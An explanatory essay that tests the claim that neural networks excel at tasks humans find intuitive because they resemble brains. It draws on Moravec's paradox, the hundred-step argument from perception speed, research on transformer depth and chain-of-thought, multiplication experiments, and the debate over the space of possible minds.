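# Why neural networks find some tasks easy, and whether they are the tasks humans do intuitively

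## The observation and the terms needed to test it

A person needs pencil, paper and several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, because the method takes a hundred single-digit products and then a sum of the rows. The same person recognises a cat in a photograph at a glance, but cannot say how. An ordinary computer program, in which a programmer has written out every step, multiplies the numbers exactly in a tiny fraction of a second, but for decades nobody managed to write one that could reliably recognise cats. A neural network is a program that gets its abilities from training on examples rather than from written-out steps. Networks recognise cats very well but are less consistent at multiplication. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave twenty products of two ten-digit numbers to several language models, which are networks that learn from large amounts of text. GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI),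 Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) and Gemini 4 Argon (Google) got all twenty right when set to work through intermediate steps before answering. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model, got none right.

People handle faces, speech and everyday language without effort, and neural networks came to handle them after hand-written programs had failed. One possible explanation, called the similarity explanation here, is that networks resemble human brains, so the same tasks are easy for both. This is hard to test as stated because "easy" and "intuitive" each refer to several properties that do not always occur together.

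### What a neural network is

A network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the weight, or strength, of the connection that carried it, adds up the results and sends on a number that depends on the total. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ puts out f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is an adjustable constant and f is some simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The units are arranged in layers. In an image classifier, the bottom layer holds the brightness of each pixel and the top layer has one unit for "cat", one for "dog" and so on. The network's answer is the label of the top unit with the highest number.

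The idea for neural networks came from the brain. In *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?*, McClelland describes neurons that adjust their activity to signals from up to a hundred thousand others and then pass the result on. He and his colleagues used that arrangement in the 1980s to model perception. But the likeness is loose, because the artificial units are much simpler than living neurons, as Sejnowski (2020) stresses in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*.

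A training program sets the network's weights. They start out random, so the first answers are random too. The network receives a picture that someone has already labelled and produces an answer. A formula called the loss, L, measures how far the answer is from the label. For every weight w, the program uses calculus to find the slope ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a small step against the slope, from w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this with more pictures, often millions of them. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s already learned from labelled examples by small changes to its weights, as Sejnowski recounts, but it had only one layer of adjustable weights and could separate only simple categories. Practical methods for training several layers arrived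 in the 1980s. Language models are first trained by the same procedure, with the next word of a text as the label.

Examples alone never determine what a learner will do with a new case. Suppose every cat in the training pictures sits in the left half of the frame. "A cat shape anywhere" and "a cat shape on the left" fit the pictures equally well, so the learner needs a built-in preference, called an inductive bias, to choose between them. Convolutional networks, the type behind the early successes in vision, apply the same small detectors at every position in the image, so they favour "a cat shape anywhere". Sejnowski traces their design to circuits in the visual cortex. This preference is one concrete example that supports the similarity explanation, because engineers copied it, at least in outline, from brains.

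### Moravec's observation

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known statement of the contrast between reasoning and perception in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is usually called Moravec's paradox.

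Three years later, Moravec (1991) gave the history in *The Universal Robot*. By his account, programs could by 1965 prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. The last figure is a rough guess, because he extrapolated it from the retina to the whole brain. He attributed the gap to evolution, since seeing and moving are ancient skills and abstract thought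 is a recent one.

These were mostly hand-written programs. Narayanan, who argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the paradox rests on a biased choice of tasks, points out that the reasoning systems Moravec praised were programs like STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks by manipulating symbols according to rules. Early vision programs were also hand-written. Sejnowski says they worked in a "blocks world", where every object was a rectangular solid with the same paint under fixed lighting. They did not work outside it, where shapes were irregular and the light changed.

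Before *Mind Children* appeared, Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had described how researchers split into two camps by the late 1950s (Newell 1983). People who wrote symbol-manipulating programs worked on games, theorems and puzzles. People who worked with continuous quantities, including Rosenblatt, tried to recognize characters, speech and images, usually with systems that learned. Each camp chose the tasks that its own kind of system could most easily approach. Newell called it a myth that higher reasoning was easy to automate and recognition hard. On his account, how easy a task is depends on the kind of system attempting it, so it makes little sense to ask how easy a task is for "computers" in general.

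Moravec knew about neural networks, and in 1991 he listed them among the well-publicised fads of the 1980s, each of which produced a few simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. But around 2012 and 2013, networks became much more accurate at recognising objects in photographs. Narayanan notes that the ideas largely dated from the 1980s and that the delay came from hardware, because researchers had only just begun to run networks on graphics processors. This fits Moravec's long-held view that vision needs enormous amounts of arithmetic. He put the human retina alone at a billion calculations a second, and in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) he recalled that on early machines a serious analysis of one image took hours.

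So the success of neural networks at perception counts against his dismissal of them. It is consistent with the 1988 observation, which described what programmers had managed up to then, but it shows that the observation is not a general law about machines.

### What makes a task intuitive

An intuitive task, such as recognising a cat, is one that a person does quickly and with little effort but cannot state the rule for. A deliberate task, such as long multiplication, is slow and is done in steps that the person is aware of and can usually describe.

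The marks often occur together, but not always. McClelland uses a well-known photograph of a Dalmatian that at first looks like random blotches of ink. A viewer may stare at it for some time before seeing the dog, so speed is missing. But nobody finds the dog through a chain of steps, and no single blotch reveals it. Fluent reading is a different kind of exception. An adult reads the word on a road sign without trying, but learned to do so over years, partly from explicit rules about letters and sounds, and can still recite some of them.

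Chess shows that the same task can be intuitive for one person and deliberate for another. A master often sees a good move at a glance, while a beginner has to calculate. The master can usually give reasons for the move, but that does not by itself fail the third mark, because giving reasons is weaker than stating the rule that produced the move. McClelland also notes that introspection is often uninformative or misleading.

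Whether a task is intuitive therefore depends on the person and how much they have practiced. Practice does not make every task intuitive. Sejnowski remarks that children work for years at simple arithmetic and end up imitating a digital computer with a one-second clock. The tasks that do become intuitive with practice complicate the similarity explanation, because networks also acquire their skills by going through a great many examples. If chess becomes intuitive for a person after thousands of games, and a network also plays well after many games, the person and the network may have nothing in common except having gone through many games.

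### Three ways for a task to be easy for a network

A task can be easy for a neural network in three senses: a network of modest size can represent the solution, training can find that solution from a feasible number of examples, and the trained network takes little compute to run. The same task can be easy in one sense and hard in another, and multiplication is the clearest example.

A network may be able to represent the solution to a task but still fail to learn it in training. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can in principle express both addition and multiplication of long numbers, but *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that in practice they have done much better at addition. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied the multiplication of two four-digit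 numbers. They first trained a two-layer transformer in the ordinary way, on problems and answers only. It got less than 1% of the products right, and a twelve-layer transformer did no better. They then trained the same two-layer design on examples that at first included the intermediate working, which they gradually removed until only the problem and answer were left. This network got 100% right, which shows that two layers were enough to represent the solution even though ordinary training had failed to find it.

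Bai and colleagues also found that the ordinary network learned the first digit and the last three digits of the product, but never the four in the middle. The last digit depends on only one pair of digits, while the fourth from the right depends on ten of the sixteen possible pairs, because of the carries. When they added a second training goal, predicting the running total at each position, the network learned the whole task without seeing any worked steps. The added goal supplied an inductive bias that the plain transformer lacked.

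The time a trained network takes to run is a separate matter. A classifier labels a photograph in one pass through its layers. Sejnowski points out that on fully parallel hardware the time for this does not depend on the size of the network, though strictly it still grows with the number of layers, because they run in sequence. For multiplication, Mohsenvand took Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that had scored zero, and trained an add-on for it covering all 2,446 single steps that can occur in his pencil-and-paper procedures. An ordinary program moves the model's view around the sheet, and the model supplies every digit of the result. The combination got all twenty ten-digit products right, but each step takes a full pass through the model. The product of 74,829 and 6,153 takes 56 steps. By Mohsenvand's timing formula, a laptop needs about six and a half seconds to multiply two six-digit numbers,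 which a pocket calculator does with no noticeable delay.

Large language models can also do long arithmetic when they write out their working at length, though it is hard to say how much of their success depends on it. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers and write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew towards a hundred digits, and most models already made errors at twenty. In Mohsenvand's test of October 2026, the models could use up to 32,768 tokens (pieces of words or numbers) on each problem, and GPT-6.1 Sol got only 3 of 220 wrong, all of them sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The two tests used different models and prompts, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better training and how much from longer working.

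### The two claims under test

People often make two claims together: that neural networks excel at the tasks humans do intuitively (the performance claim), and that they do so because they resemble humans (the similarity explanation). Even if the performance claim is true, the similarity explanation could be false, because something else might make the same tasks easy for both networks and humans. If the performance claim is false, there is no pattern for the similarity explanation to explain.

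The version of the performance claim worth testing is that networks learn intuitive tasks more easily than deliberate ones, or need less computation to perform them. This is still an open question. The stronger version, that networks can do intuitive tasks but not deliberate ones, is already wrong, since the best models can now multiply ten-digit numbers.

The similarity explanation has at least two versions. The first is that the human brain recognises things so fast that it can only have gone through a few stages in sequence, and a network with few layers could do the same. The second is that networks built and trained by humans are close to humans in the space of possible minds, which is the set of all the ways a mind could be built.

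The main rival explanations don't depend on networks resembling brains. One is that images and sentences have a structure that any good learner can exploit, whatever it is made of. The evolutionary view is that the skills people find effortless should be the hardest to copy, which is the opposite of what resemblance would predict. A third view is that networks do well where examples are plentiful or where it is easy to check whether an answer is right.

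Board games show how the similarity and feedback explanations differ. McClelland describes AlphaZero, a network-based program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against earlier versions of itself. A defender of the similarity explanation can attribute this success to chess being intuitive for masters. If the feedback explanation is right, all that matters is that every game ends in a result the program can check, so AlphaZero should have done just as well even if no human had ever found chess intuitive.

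## The argument from the speed of human perception

Ilya Sutskever, in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a blog post of January 2015, gave the best-known argument that a neural network should be able to do what people do at a glance. He had helped build the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. His argument needs only two numbers, the speed of a neuron and the time people take to recognise something:

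1. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second.
2. People can recognise an object, a face or an emotion in about 0.1 seconds.
3. In that time a neuron can fire at most 100 × 0.1 = 10 times. The brain may do an enormous number of things side by side, but it gets through only about ten steps in sequence.
4. One layer of an artificial network is also a step in which many simple operations happen side by side.
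5. So a large network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds, provided its weights have the right values.

The argument depends on how many serial steps perception needs, where a serial step is one that must wait for the result of the step before it. Sutskever called his conclusion a plausible hypothesis rather than a scientific fact, because real neurons might be much more or much less powerful than artificial ones.

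The conclusion would mean little without a limit on the network's size. A network with a single layer between input and output can solve any recognition task if it has one unit for every possible picture. There are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, a number with more than three thousand digits, while the brain has only roughly 86 billion neurons. If the argument holds, some network of few layers and imaginable size can represent the solution, which is the first of the three senses in which a task can be easy for a network.

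Sutskever wrote that if even one person can do a highly complex task in a fraction of a second, a large network could do it too. By that reasoning, a chess master's ability to see a good move at a glance is evidence that a fairly shallow network could find good moves without calculating ahead.

### From brains to machines

The reasoning is older than Sutskever's use of it. He recalled seeing it in a paper from the early 1980s when Beyer interviewed him for *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (2015). Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had published a version in 1982. Their version concerned tasks that take up to a second, such as recognising a word, which leave time for about a hundred sequential steps. Computer programs of the time needed thousands or millions of instructions for such tasks, if they could do them at all. *Computational Constraints from Biology* (Feldman,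 1984) described the "remarkably small number of sequential time steps" as the most obvious limit that biology places on theories of thought.

Researchers in the 1980s used the hundred-step argument to conclude that the brain must do a great many things at once. Sutskever applied the argument to machines. If the brain needs only a few parallel steps for a task, a machine with only a few parallel steps might be enough for the same task.

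The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn held that thinking manipulates symbols according to rules. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they answered the hundred-step argument by saying that speed depends on how a brain carries out a process, and that a rule-based system can apply many rules at once. This is a good reply to someone who uses the hundred steps to argue that the mind contains no symbols. It is much weaker against Sutskever's argument, which only requires that the brain finish in a few steps, whatever higher-level process those steps carry out.

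Recognition had been hard to time because the delay before someone presses a button includes the time to move a finger. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, recorded brain activity instead. They showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if the photograph contained an animal. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, the recordings showed a signal specific to trials on which the person had to hold back a response. By then the brain had processed the photographs enough to distinguish those with animals from those without.

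Practice did not make this any faster. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization* (Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues, 2001), people trained for three weeks on a subset of the photographs, then categorised new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers inferred that vision goes through a number of stages that cannot be compressed. This supports Sutskever's argument because he treats time as a count of stages.

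### How well the premises hold

The estimate of ten steps, and so of ten layers, is rough because it depends on how fast neurons are assumed to fire. At 100 firings a second, the 150 milliseconds that Thorpe and colleagues measured allows fifteen steps. Ron Mallon, in lecture notes on the hundred-step argument, puts the rate at between 100 and 1,000 changes of state a second, which would permit up to 150 steps. Fodor and Pylyshyn put the time for one firing at tens of milliseconds, and a firing time of 30 milliseconds allows only five steps. All these numbers are small compared with the millions of instructions in an ordinary program, so the general point still holds.

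A harder problem is how much a neuron does in one step. Mallon compares such a step to pressing "print" on a computer, which is one step for the user but many for the machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that chemical processes in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its signals, run on many time scales, and that firing may not be the only event that matters.

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev and colleagues measured how many layers an artificial network needs to imitate one neuron. They trained networks to predict, to the millisecond, how a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex would respond to many patterns of input. A close match took five to eight layers. Most of that depth was needed to reproduce the effect of NMDA receptors, whose response to an incoming signal depends on the voltage already present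 at that spot. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

If each of the ten steps took five to eight artificial layers, a network would need 50 to 80 layers to match what a person can recognise at a glance. That is probably too high, because recognising a cat may not depend on reproducing every neuron's timing to the millisecond. Still, the best vision networks grew past ten layers. The 2012 winner had eight layers of adjustable weights, and three years later Sutskever told Beyer that the leading networks had become deeper every year and had reached 25 steps or more. Sutskever took this as a sign that depth gives a network its power. The trend is also what one would expect if an artificial layer does less computation than one step in the brain.

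Unlike a simple stack of layers, the visual cortex also has connections that run backwards, from later areas to earlier ones. Kohitij Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution of core object recognition behavior*, looked for images that monkeys and people recognised easily but networks without feedback got wrong. They then recorded from the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the visual pathway. They could read the object's identity from the recordings about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for images the networks handled well, which suggests that the brain was using the extra time to send signals around feedback loops.

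The speed argument still holds if the brain uses feedback, because each pass around a loop takes time. Three copies of a circuit in sequence, all with the same weights, give the same result as passing a signal through one circuit three times. At ten milliseconds a step, the extra 30 milliseconds come to about three more layers. Kar and colleagues found that very deep networks predicted the later brain responses better than shallower ones did. So loops only slightly increase the number of steps needed for difficult images.

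### A solution that exists still has to be found

Even if the right weights exist, training has to find them, and Sutskever treated this as a separate condition. He called it a very fortunate fact that the standard training procedure works on the problems that come up in practice, since in the worst case there is no reason to expect it to. Finding the best network with just three hidden units is NP-hard for some sets of examples, meaning that no known method solves every such case in a feasible time. He also failed to train a network on parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s) once the strings reached 31 digits.

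The multiplication experiment by Bai and colleagues shows the same gap between a solution existing and being found, and the history of object recognition is a larger example. The hundred-step argument was in print by 1982, but networks did not become good at recognising objects in photographs until about 2012. If the argument is sound, a solution of manageable size existed throughout those thirty years. According to Sutskever, what had been missing was fast computers, large datasets and knowledge of how to train deep networks. On the *Ilya Sutskever* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled becoming confident in 2010, when James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch, all its layers together.

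The speed argument therefore cannot explain by itself why networks succeeded at perception. It also supports the similarity explanation less than it first seems to. It requires only that a brain and a network both do many simple things at once in a few serial steps, and they could do this while representing a face in completely different ways.

### Tasks that take longer than a glance

Andrew Ng, who led AI research at Baidu and helped found Google's deep learning group, gave managers a rule of thumb in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016). He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than one second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. He was describing networks that learn from many labelled examples to turn an input into a simple response, as most commercial AI did in 2016.

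The rule is now badly out of date as a guide to the limits of AI. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants get four and a half hours for every three problems. Evaluators now rate models by how many hours a skilled person would need for the tasks the models can complete.

The speed argument helps explain why one second was a sensible boundary. At 100 firings per second, someone who thinks for a minute has time for 6,000 firings in sequence, so a network that copied them with one layer per firing would need 6,000 layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, had 96. If a deliberate task uses thousands of serial steps, a single pass through 96 layers should not be able to do it.

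But some tasks take people a long time for other reasons, such as how little they can hold in mind at once. Sutskever notes that a network with two hidden layers and a modest number of units can sort N numbers of N binary digits each, and he trained a small network to sort ten six-digit binary numbers. Hardly anyone could do that in a tenth of a second. Human slowness is therefore an unreliable sign that a task needs many serial steps, each depending on the result of the one before.

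Five upside-down cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Someone reads out ten swaps by position: 1–3, 2–5, 3–4, 1–2, 4–5, 3–5, 1–4, 2–3, 1–5, 2–4. The first swap moves the ball to position 3, and the second leaves it there. It then goes to 4, stays, goes to 5, goes back to 3, stays, goes to 2, stays, and finishes at 4. Nobody can tell whether the last swap moves the ball without knowing where it was after the ninth. If the first swap had been 1–2 instead of 1–3, the ball would have finished at 5.

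The obvious method takes one serial step per swap. A parallel machine needs fewer steps because it can combine swaps before locating the ball. Some units compute how the first two swaps rearrange all five cups, while others do the same for the third and fourth, and so on. The next round combines those results in pairs. Ten swaps become five rearrangements, then three, then two, then one, so ten swaps take four rounds and a thousand take ten.

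The number of rounds still grows, though slowly, while a network's number of layers is fixed once it is built. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, storing its internal numbers to limited precision, can do no more than a threshold circuit of fixed depth, whose components check whether enough of their inputs are on. Most specialists believe that such circuits cannot follow five cups through arbitrarily long lists unless the circuits become impossibly large, though nobody has proved it. With three or four cups, a fixed number of layers is enough in principle.

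A model with dozens of layers has ample room for the four rounds needed to follow ten swaps in one pass, so this limit doesn't explain why it fails. The practical difficulty is again that training has to discover the pairing method, or one as good.

### What writing out the steps adds

A language model produces text one token at a time. Each new token takes a full pass through the layers, and the input includes everything written so far. If the model writes "3" after the first swap, the next pass can use that 3 and the second swap to work out and write the new position, so no pass has to handle more than one swap. If the model has 40 layers and writes down ten positions, the longest chain of dependent steps is about 400 layers long instead of 40, with the same weights.

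How much this helps depends on how much the model writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that working adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Working that grows in proportion to the input is enough for the cups. If the working can be polynomial in length, meaning limited by some fixed power of the input's length, a transformer can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

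Guhao Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, reached a similar result for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. If the same unproved belief about circuits is true, a transformer of fixed depth that answers directly would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's length. A transformer of constant size can solve these problems by writing out the working. In their experiments, transformers trained on worked steps solved such tasks reliably, while those trained to answer directly did not.

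Sutskever had expected something like this in 2015, when he told Beyer that models that could do more sequential computation should be even more successful. He compared the extra computation to letting a parallel computer run for more steps.

Reasoning models, which companies began to release in late 2024, are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested how many steps in a row language models can carry out. They gave the models a list that assigned a number to each word and asked for a running total over a sequence of words, so the models needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to plan. Without written reasoning, even large models struggled to combine more than a step or two before answering, while GPT-5 with its reasoning switched on carried out more than a thousand.

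Long chains of steps are still prone to error. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, a chain of a thousand steps succeeds only 37% of the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A model that checks its working can do better than this, but length still matters. GPT-6.1 Sol's few errors in Mohsenvand's test were all on very long sums.

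*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* proves that, for at least some tasks, an idealised kind of transformer must write out more steps as the problem gets larger. Extra hardware does little to speed this up, because the model must produce each token before it can start on the next. A classifier needs one pass to recognise a cat, while a reasoning model may need thousands of successive passes for a long calculation. People face much the same difference between a glance and several minutes with pencil and paper, but so would any machine that works in parallel steps, however little it resembled a brain.

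## The argument that networks lie near humans in the space of possible minds

A broader version of the similarity explanation does not depend on how fast neurons fire. It places all possible minds in a space where similar minds are close together. If the networks that people build and train are close to human minds in this space, that may explain why both find the same tasks easy. Most of the writers who debated this were asking whether future AI systems would share human motives, and only some of their arguments also apply to abilities.

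### How large the space is

The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed the idea in 1984, in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. He wanted researchers to stop looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without. In passages that Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman points out that adults differ from infants, people from chimpanzees and mice, and even identical computers from each other if they run different programs. He proposed describing each system by what it can and cannot do, then explaining what gives it those abilities. He expected the space to have gaps and "not two but many extremes", rather than a single scale from simple minds to clever ones.

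The space of possible minds includes far more than the minds that exist. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every AI that people might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many minds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, used the idea of a space of possible minds in 2008 to warn against general predictions about what AIs will do. He pictured the space as a huge sphere and all of humanity as a tiny dot in it, because members of a species that reproduces sexually cannot differ much in their basic design. He wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He also argued that a trillion bits can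 specify about 2^1,000,000,000,000 different minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

Counting possible minds does not show which ones people are likely to build. Almost all possible pictures look like static, but cameras hardly ever take pictures like that. Yudkowsky concluded only that nobody should assume that all minds do something, or that none do. That is a good reason not to assume that networks are near humans, but it does not show that they are far away.

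### Why the minds people build might be alike

Quintin Pope, who studies how values form in humans and AI systems, replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 that the sphere is a misleading picture, because real data with many dimensions hardly ever fill the space available to them. For example, if photographs of a head turning from left to right have 10,000 pixels each, then each photograph is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. But the angle of the head accounts for nearly all the differences between the photographs, so they lie along a thin curve and their intrinsic dimension is one. Pope likewise expected the powerful minds that people could build in the near future to take up a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

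Pope's reason was that few learning processes work well. He thought brains and the leading AI systems of 2023 both learned a great deal by prediction and a small amount from reward. A language model learns to predict the next word, and a brain, in his view, learns to predict what it will see and hear next. Reward then steers the result towards useful behaviour. Most of the researchers behind language models were looking for whatever learned language best, not trying to copy the brain, so Pope took the similarity as a sign that there are few alternatives.

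The agreement is not fully independent, because those researchers started from networks whose basic arrangement was based on neurons. Since 2023, companies have also relied much more on rewards in training, especially for problems where a program can check the answer.

Pope argued that a given learning process and dataset leave little room for variation. He cited two experiments. In one, researchers joined the first part of one trained network to the last part of another, separately trained network, and the combination worked. In the other, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. But they had found those 40 directions by first training the network in the ordinary way and recording the path its weights took. The experiment therefore shows that a training run can follow a simple path, but it doesn't show that all trained networks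 share the same 40 dimensions. Both experiments compared networks only with other networks, so neither can show that networks lie near humans.

The last part of Pope's case concerned the training data. AI companies train their models mainly on text that people wrote, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pope concluded that this makes networks more like humans than the learning process alone would.

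Having few dimensions of variation does not by itself put two minds close together. Two towns on a straight road differ in only one coordinate but can be a thousand kilometres apart. A reader of Pope's reply made a similar objection, supposing that minds vary in 40 dimensions and that humans all have the same values on 37 of them and differ on three. That is still Yudkowsky's picture of a species that shares one design with small variations. If each of the 37 had only ten possible settings, humans would share one of 10^37 possible combinations.

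Pope answered that some dimensions matter more than others. The design of a network and its training procedure contain little information compared with its training data, so he thinks the data do most to determine where a mind ends up. He pointed out that developers had already got far towards human-like behaviour just by training on human data, but conceded that huge gaps remained between what language models and brains learn from.

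The argument is plausible for much of what a network learns, but a design difference small enough to describe in one sentence can decide whether a task is possible at all. Suppose a network has to compress its entire input into a memory of 1,000 bits. It cannot reliably repeat more than about 300 random digits, because beyond that length the number of possible strings exceeds the number of states the memory can be in. A transformer keeps a separate record for each token in its input, so it can look back at the digits one by one. Training the first network on more human text would not remove its limit.

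### Training as a partial copy of people

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and deep learning, argued that genes mostly specify the brain's learning machinery and that nearly everything else in an adult mind comes from experience. As part of his evidence, he cited a 2000 experiment in which researchers rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to the brain area that normally processes sound. That area developed edge detectors and supported vision, though not quite as well as the normal visual area does. Cannell reasoned that if experience determines what a part of the brain becomes, AI systems that run similar learning procedures on similar data could end up with similar minds.

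A commenter objected that a foal can walk within hours of birth, before it has had much chance to learn, and that the same brain areas do the same jobs in different people and even in different species. Cannell replied that the layout could mostly reflect which areas are closest to which inputs, and he accepted that some motor circuits are inborn. Both thought a brain starts with some structure, but they disagreed about how much.

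In 2023 Cannell added an argument from distillation, which means training one network on the inputs and outputs of another system so that it learns to behave like that system. A large record of inputs and outputs is enough to make a partial copy, even without seeing inside the original. Cannell argued that human writing is such a record, so training a language model on the internet partly distills human minds. The same goes for training an image classifier on photographs people have labelled. If he is right, the width of the space of possible minds does not matter, because training moves the network towards humans wherever it starts.

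If language models are copies of people, they should share human biases and limits. Cannell said he had predicted that they would, and he gave examples from the models of the time, which could write poems and code but struggled to multiply and were susceptible to flattery.

Multiplication is a poor example of networks resembling humans, because people and transformers can both be bad at multiplying without written steps for different reasons. Bai and colleagues' transformer failed at it after training only on problems and correct answers, so it could not have copied the weakness from people.

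Some human limits do not carry over to language models at all. Most people can repeat only about seven random digits after hearing them once, but a good language model can copy hundreds, even though it learned from text written by people with that limit. Distillation passes on a limit only if the limit shows in the text, and this one rarely does because people who write out long numbers usually have the number in front of them.

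### Predicting people and being like them

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that training on human text makes a network human-like in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. Learning this does not make her drunk. Being drunk would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol. Repeatedly adjusting her brain to improve the predictions would therefore steer it away from drunkenness.

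A person can predict what an angry friend will do by feeling a little of the anger, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this works only because people share the same basic brain structure. A language model does not start with that structure, and it has to learn to predict many different people, which they conclude is a different task from being a person.

This is a good objection to inferring anger or drunkenness from behaviour, since someone who acts drunk may be sober. It is a much weaker objection to inferring an ability, because someone who could predict every move of a chess champion could play like one. Similarly, a network that predicts the right digits for any product it is given can multiply. So a model can acquire human abilities from human text even if it works nothing like a human.

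The comparison with an actress is a better guide to a model's weaknesses. Suppose a pupil's homework contains the line 7 × 8 = 54. To predict pages like this, a model has to give 54 a reasonable probability when the earlier answers contain many mistakes, but in a textbook it has to give 56 nearly all the probability. A model that does both well has learned the pupil's mistake but can still produce the right answer.

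Predicting a text can also be much harder than writing it. In 2023, Yudkowsky gave the example of a list in which each entry is the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the entry "8051, 83, 97" could have picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that works from left to right gets 8051 first and has to factorise it to predict the 83. A computer can instantly multiply two primes that are hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Training on human text therefore does not guarantee that a network will find the same tasks easy as the writers did.

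### Different training, different abilities

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues in *The space of minds* (2025) that language models are a non-animal form of intelligence. He treats all animal intelligence as a single point or small cloud in the space of possible minds, because natural selection shaped all of it. Animals have to keep a body alive, compete for status and deal with others of their kind. Language models learn to imitate human text and then to solve particular kinds of problem for reward, and companies favour the versions that keep users coming back.

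Karpathy expects these pressures to produce different patterns of ability. An animal that fails at any one task may die, so evolution favours all-round competence. A language model faces no such threat, so its abilities are uneven and depend on exactly what it was trained to do. His example is counting the r's in "strawberry", which language models were notorious for getting wrong.

Training pressure may not fully explain the failure to count letters, because a language model receives its input as tokens, which do not list the letters separately. Whatever the cause, the failure counts against the claim that networks lie near humans in their abilities, since a child who knows the alphabet can count letters.

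Animals are not as even in their abilities as Karpathy suggests, either. People are bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers, which our distant ancestors did not need to do to survive. Whether abilities look uneven depends on the standard of comparison, and human abilities look very uneven next to those of a pocket calculator. Karpathy also accepts that language models are not cleanly separate from animal intelligence, since they learn from things that humans made. His disagreement with Pope is largely about how much that human material matters compared with everything else that shapes a model.

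In an essay on whether safe AI systems need human-like motives, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it plausible that training on human text gives networks many human-like representations. Researchers have found representations in networks that people can interpret, though he adds that these findings suffer from serious selection effects. He also warns that anyone who claims networks are like humans has to specify the level at which the likeness holds. Human behaviour also comes from a tangle of circuits and rules of thumb, so finding a different tangle in a network does little to settle whether the network is human-like. He looks instead at what the whole system does.

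One of Carlsmith's examples is recognising cats. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to make the network mislabel them, often too slightly for a person to notice. This suggests that classifiers do not identify cats quite as people do. They can still reliably label ordinary photographs, including ones unlike their training data. So a network can be good at an intuitive task while working differently from a person, and its success is only weak evidence of resemblance.

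### Resemblance in design, learning and data

A network can resemble a person in its design, in how it learns or in what it learns from. People who argue about the space of possible minds often treat these similarities as one, but each leads to different predictions about which tasks will be easy.

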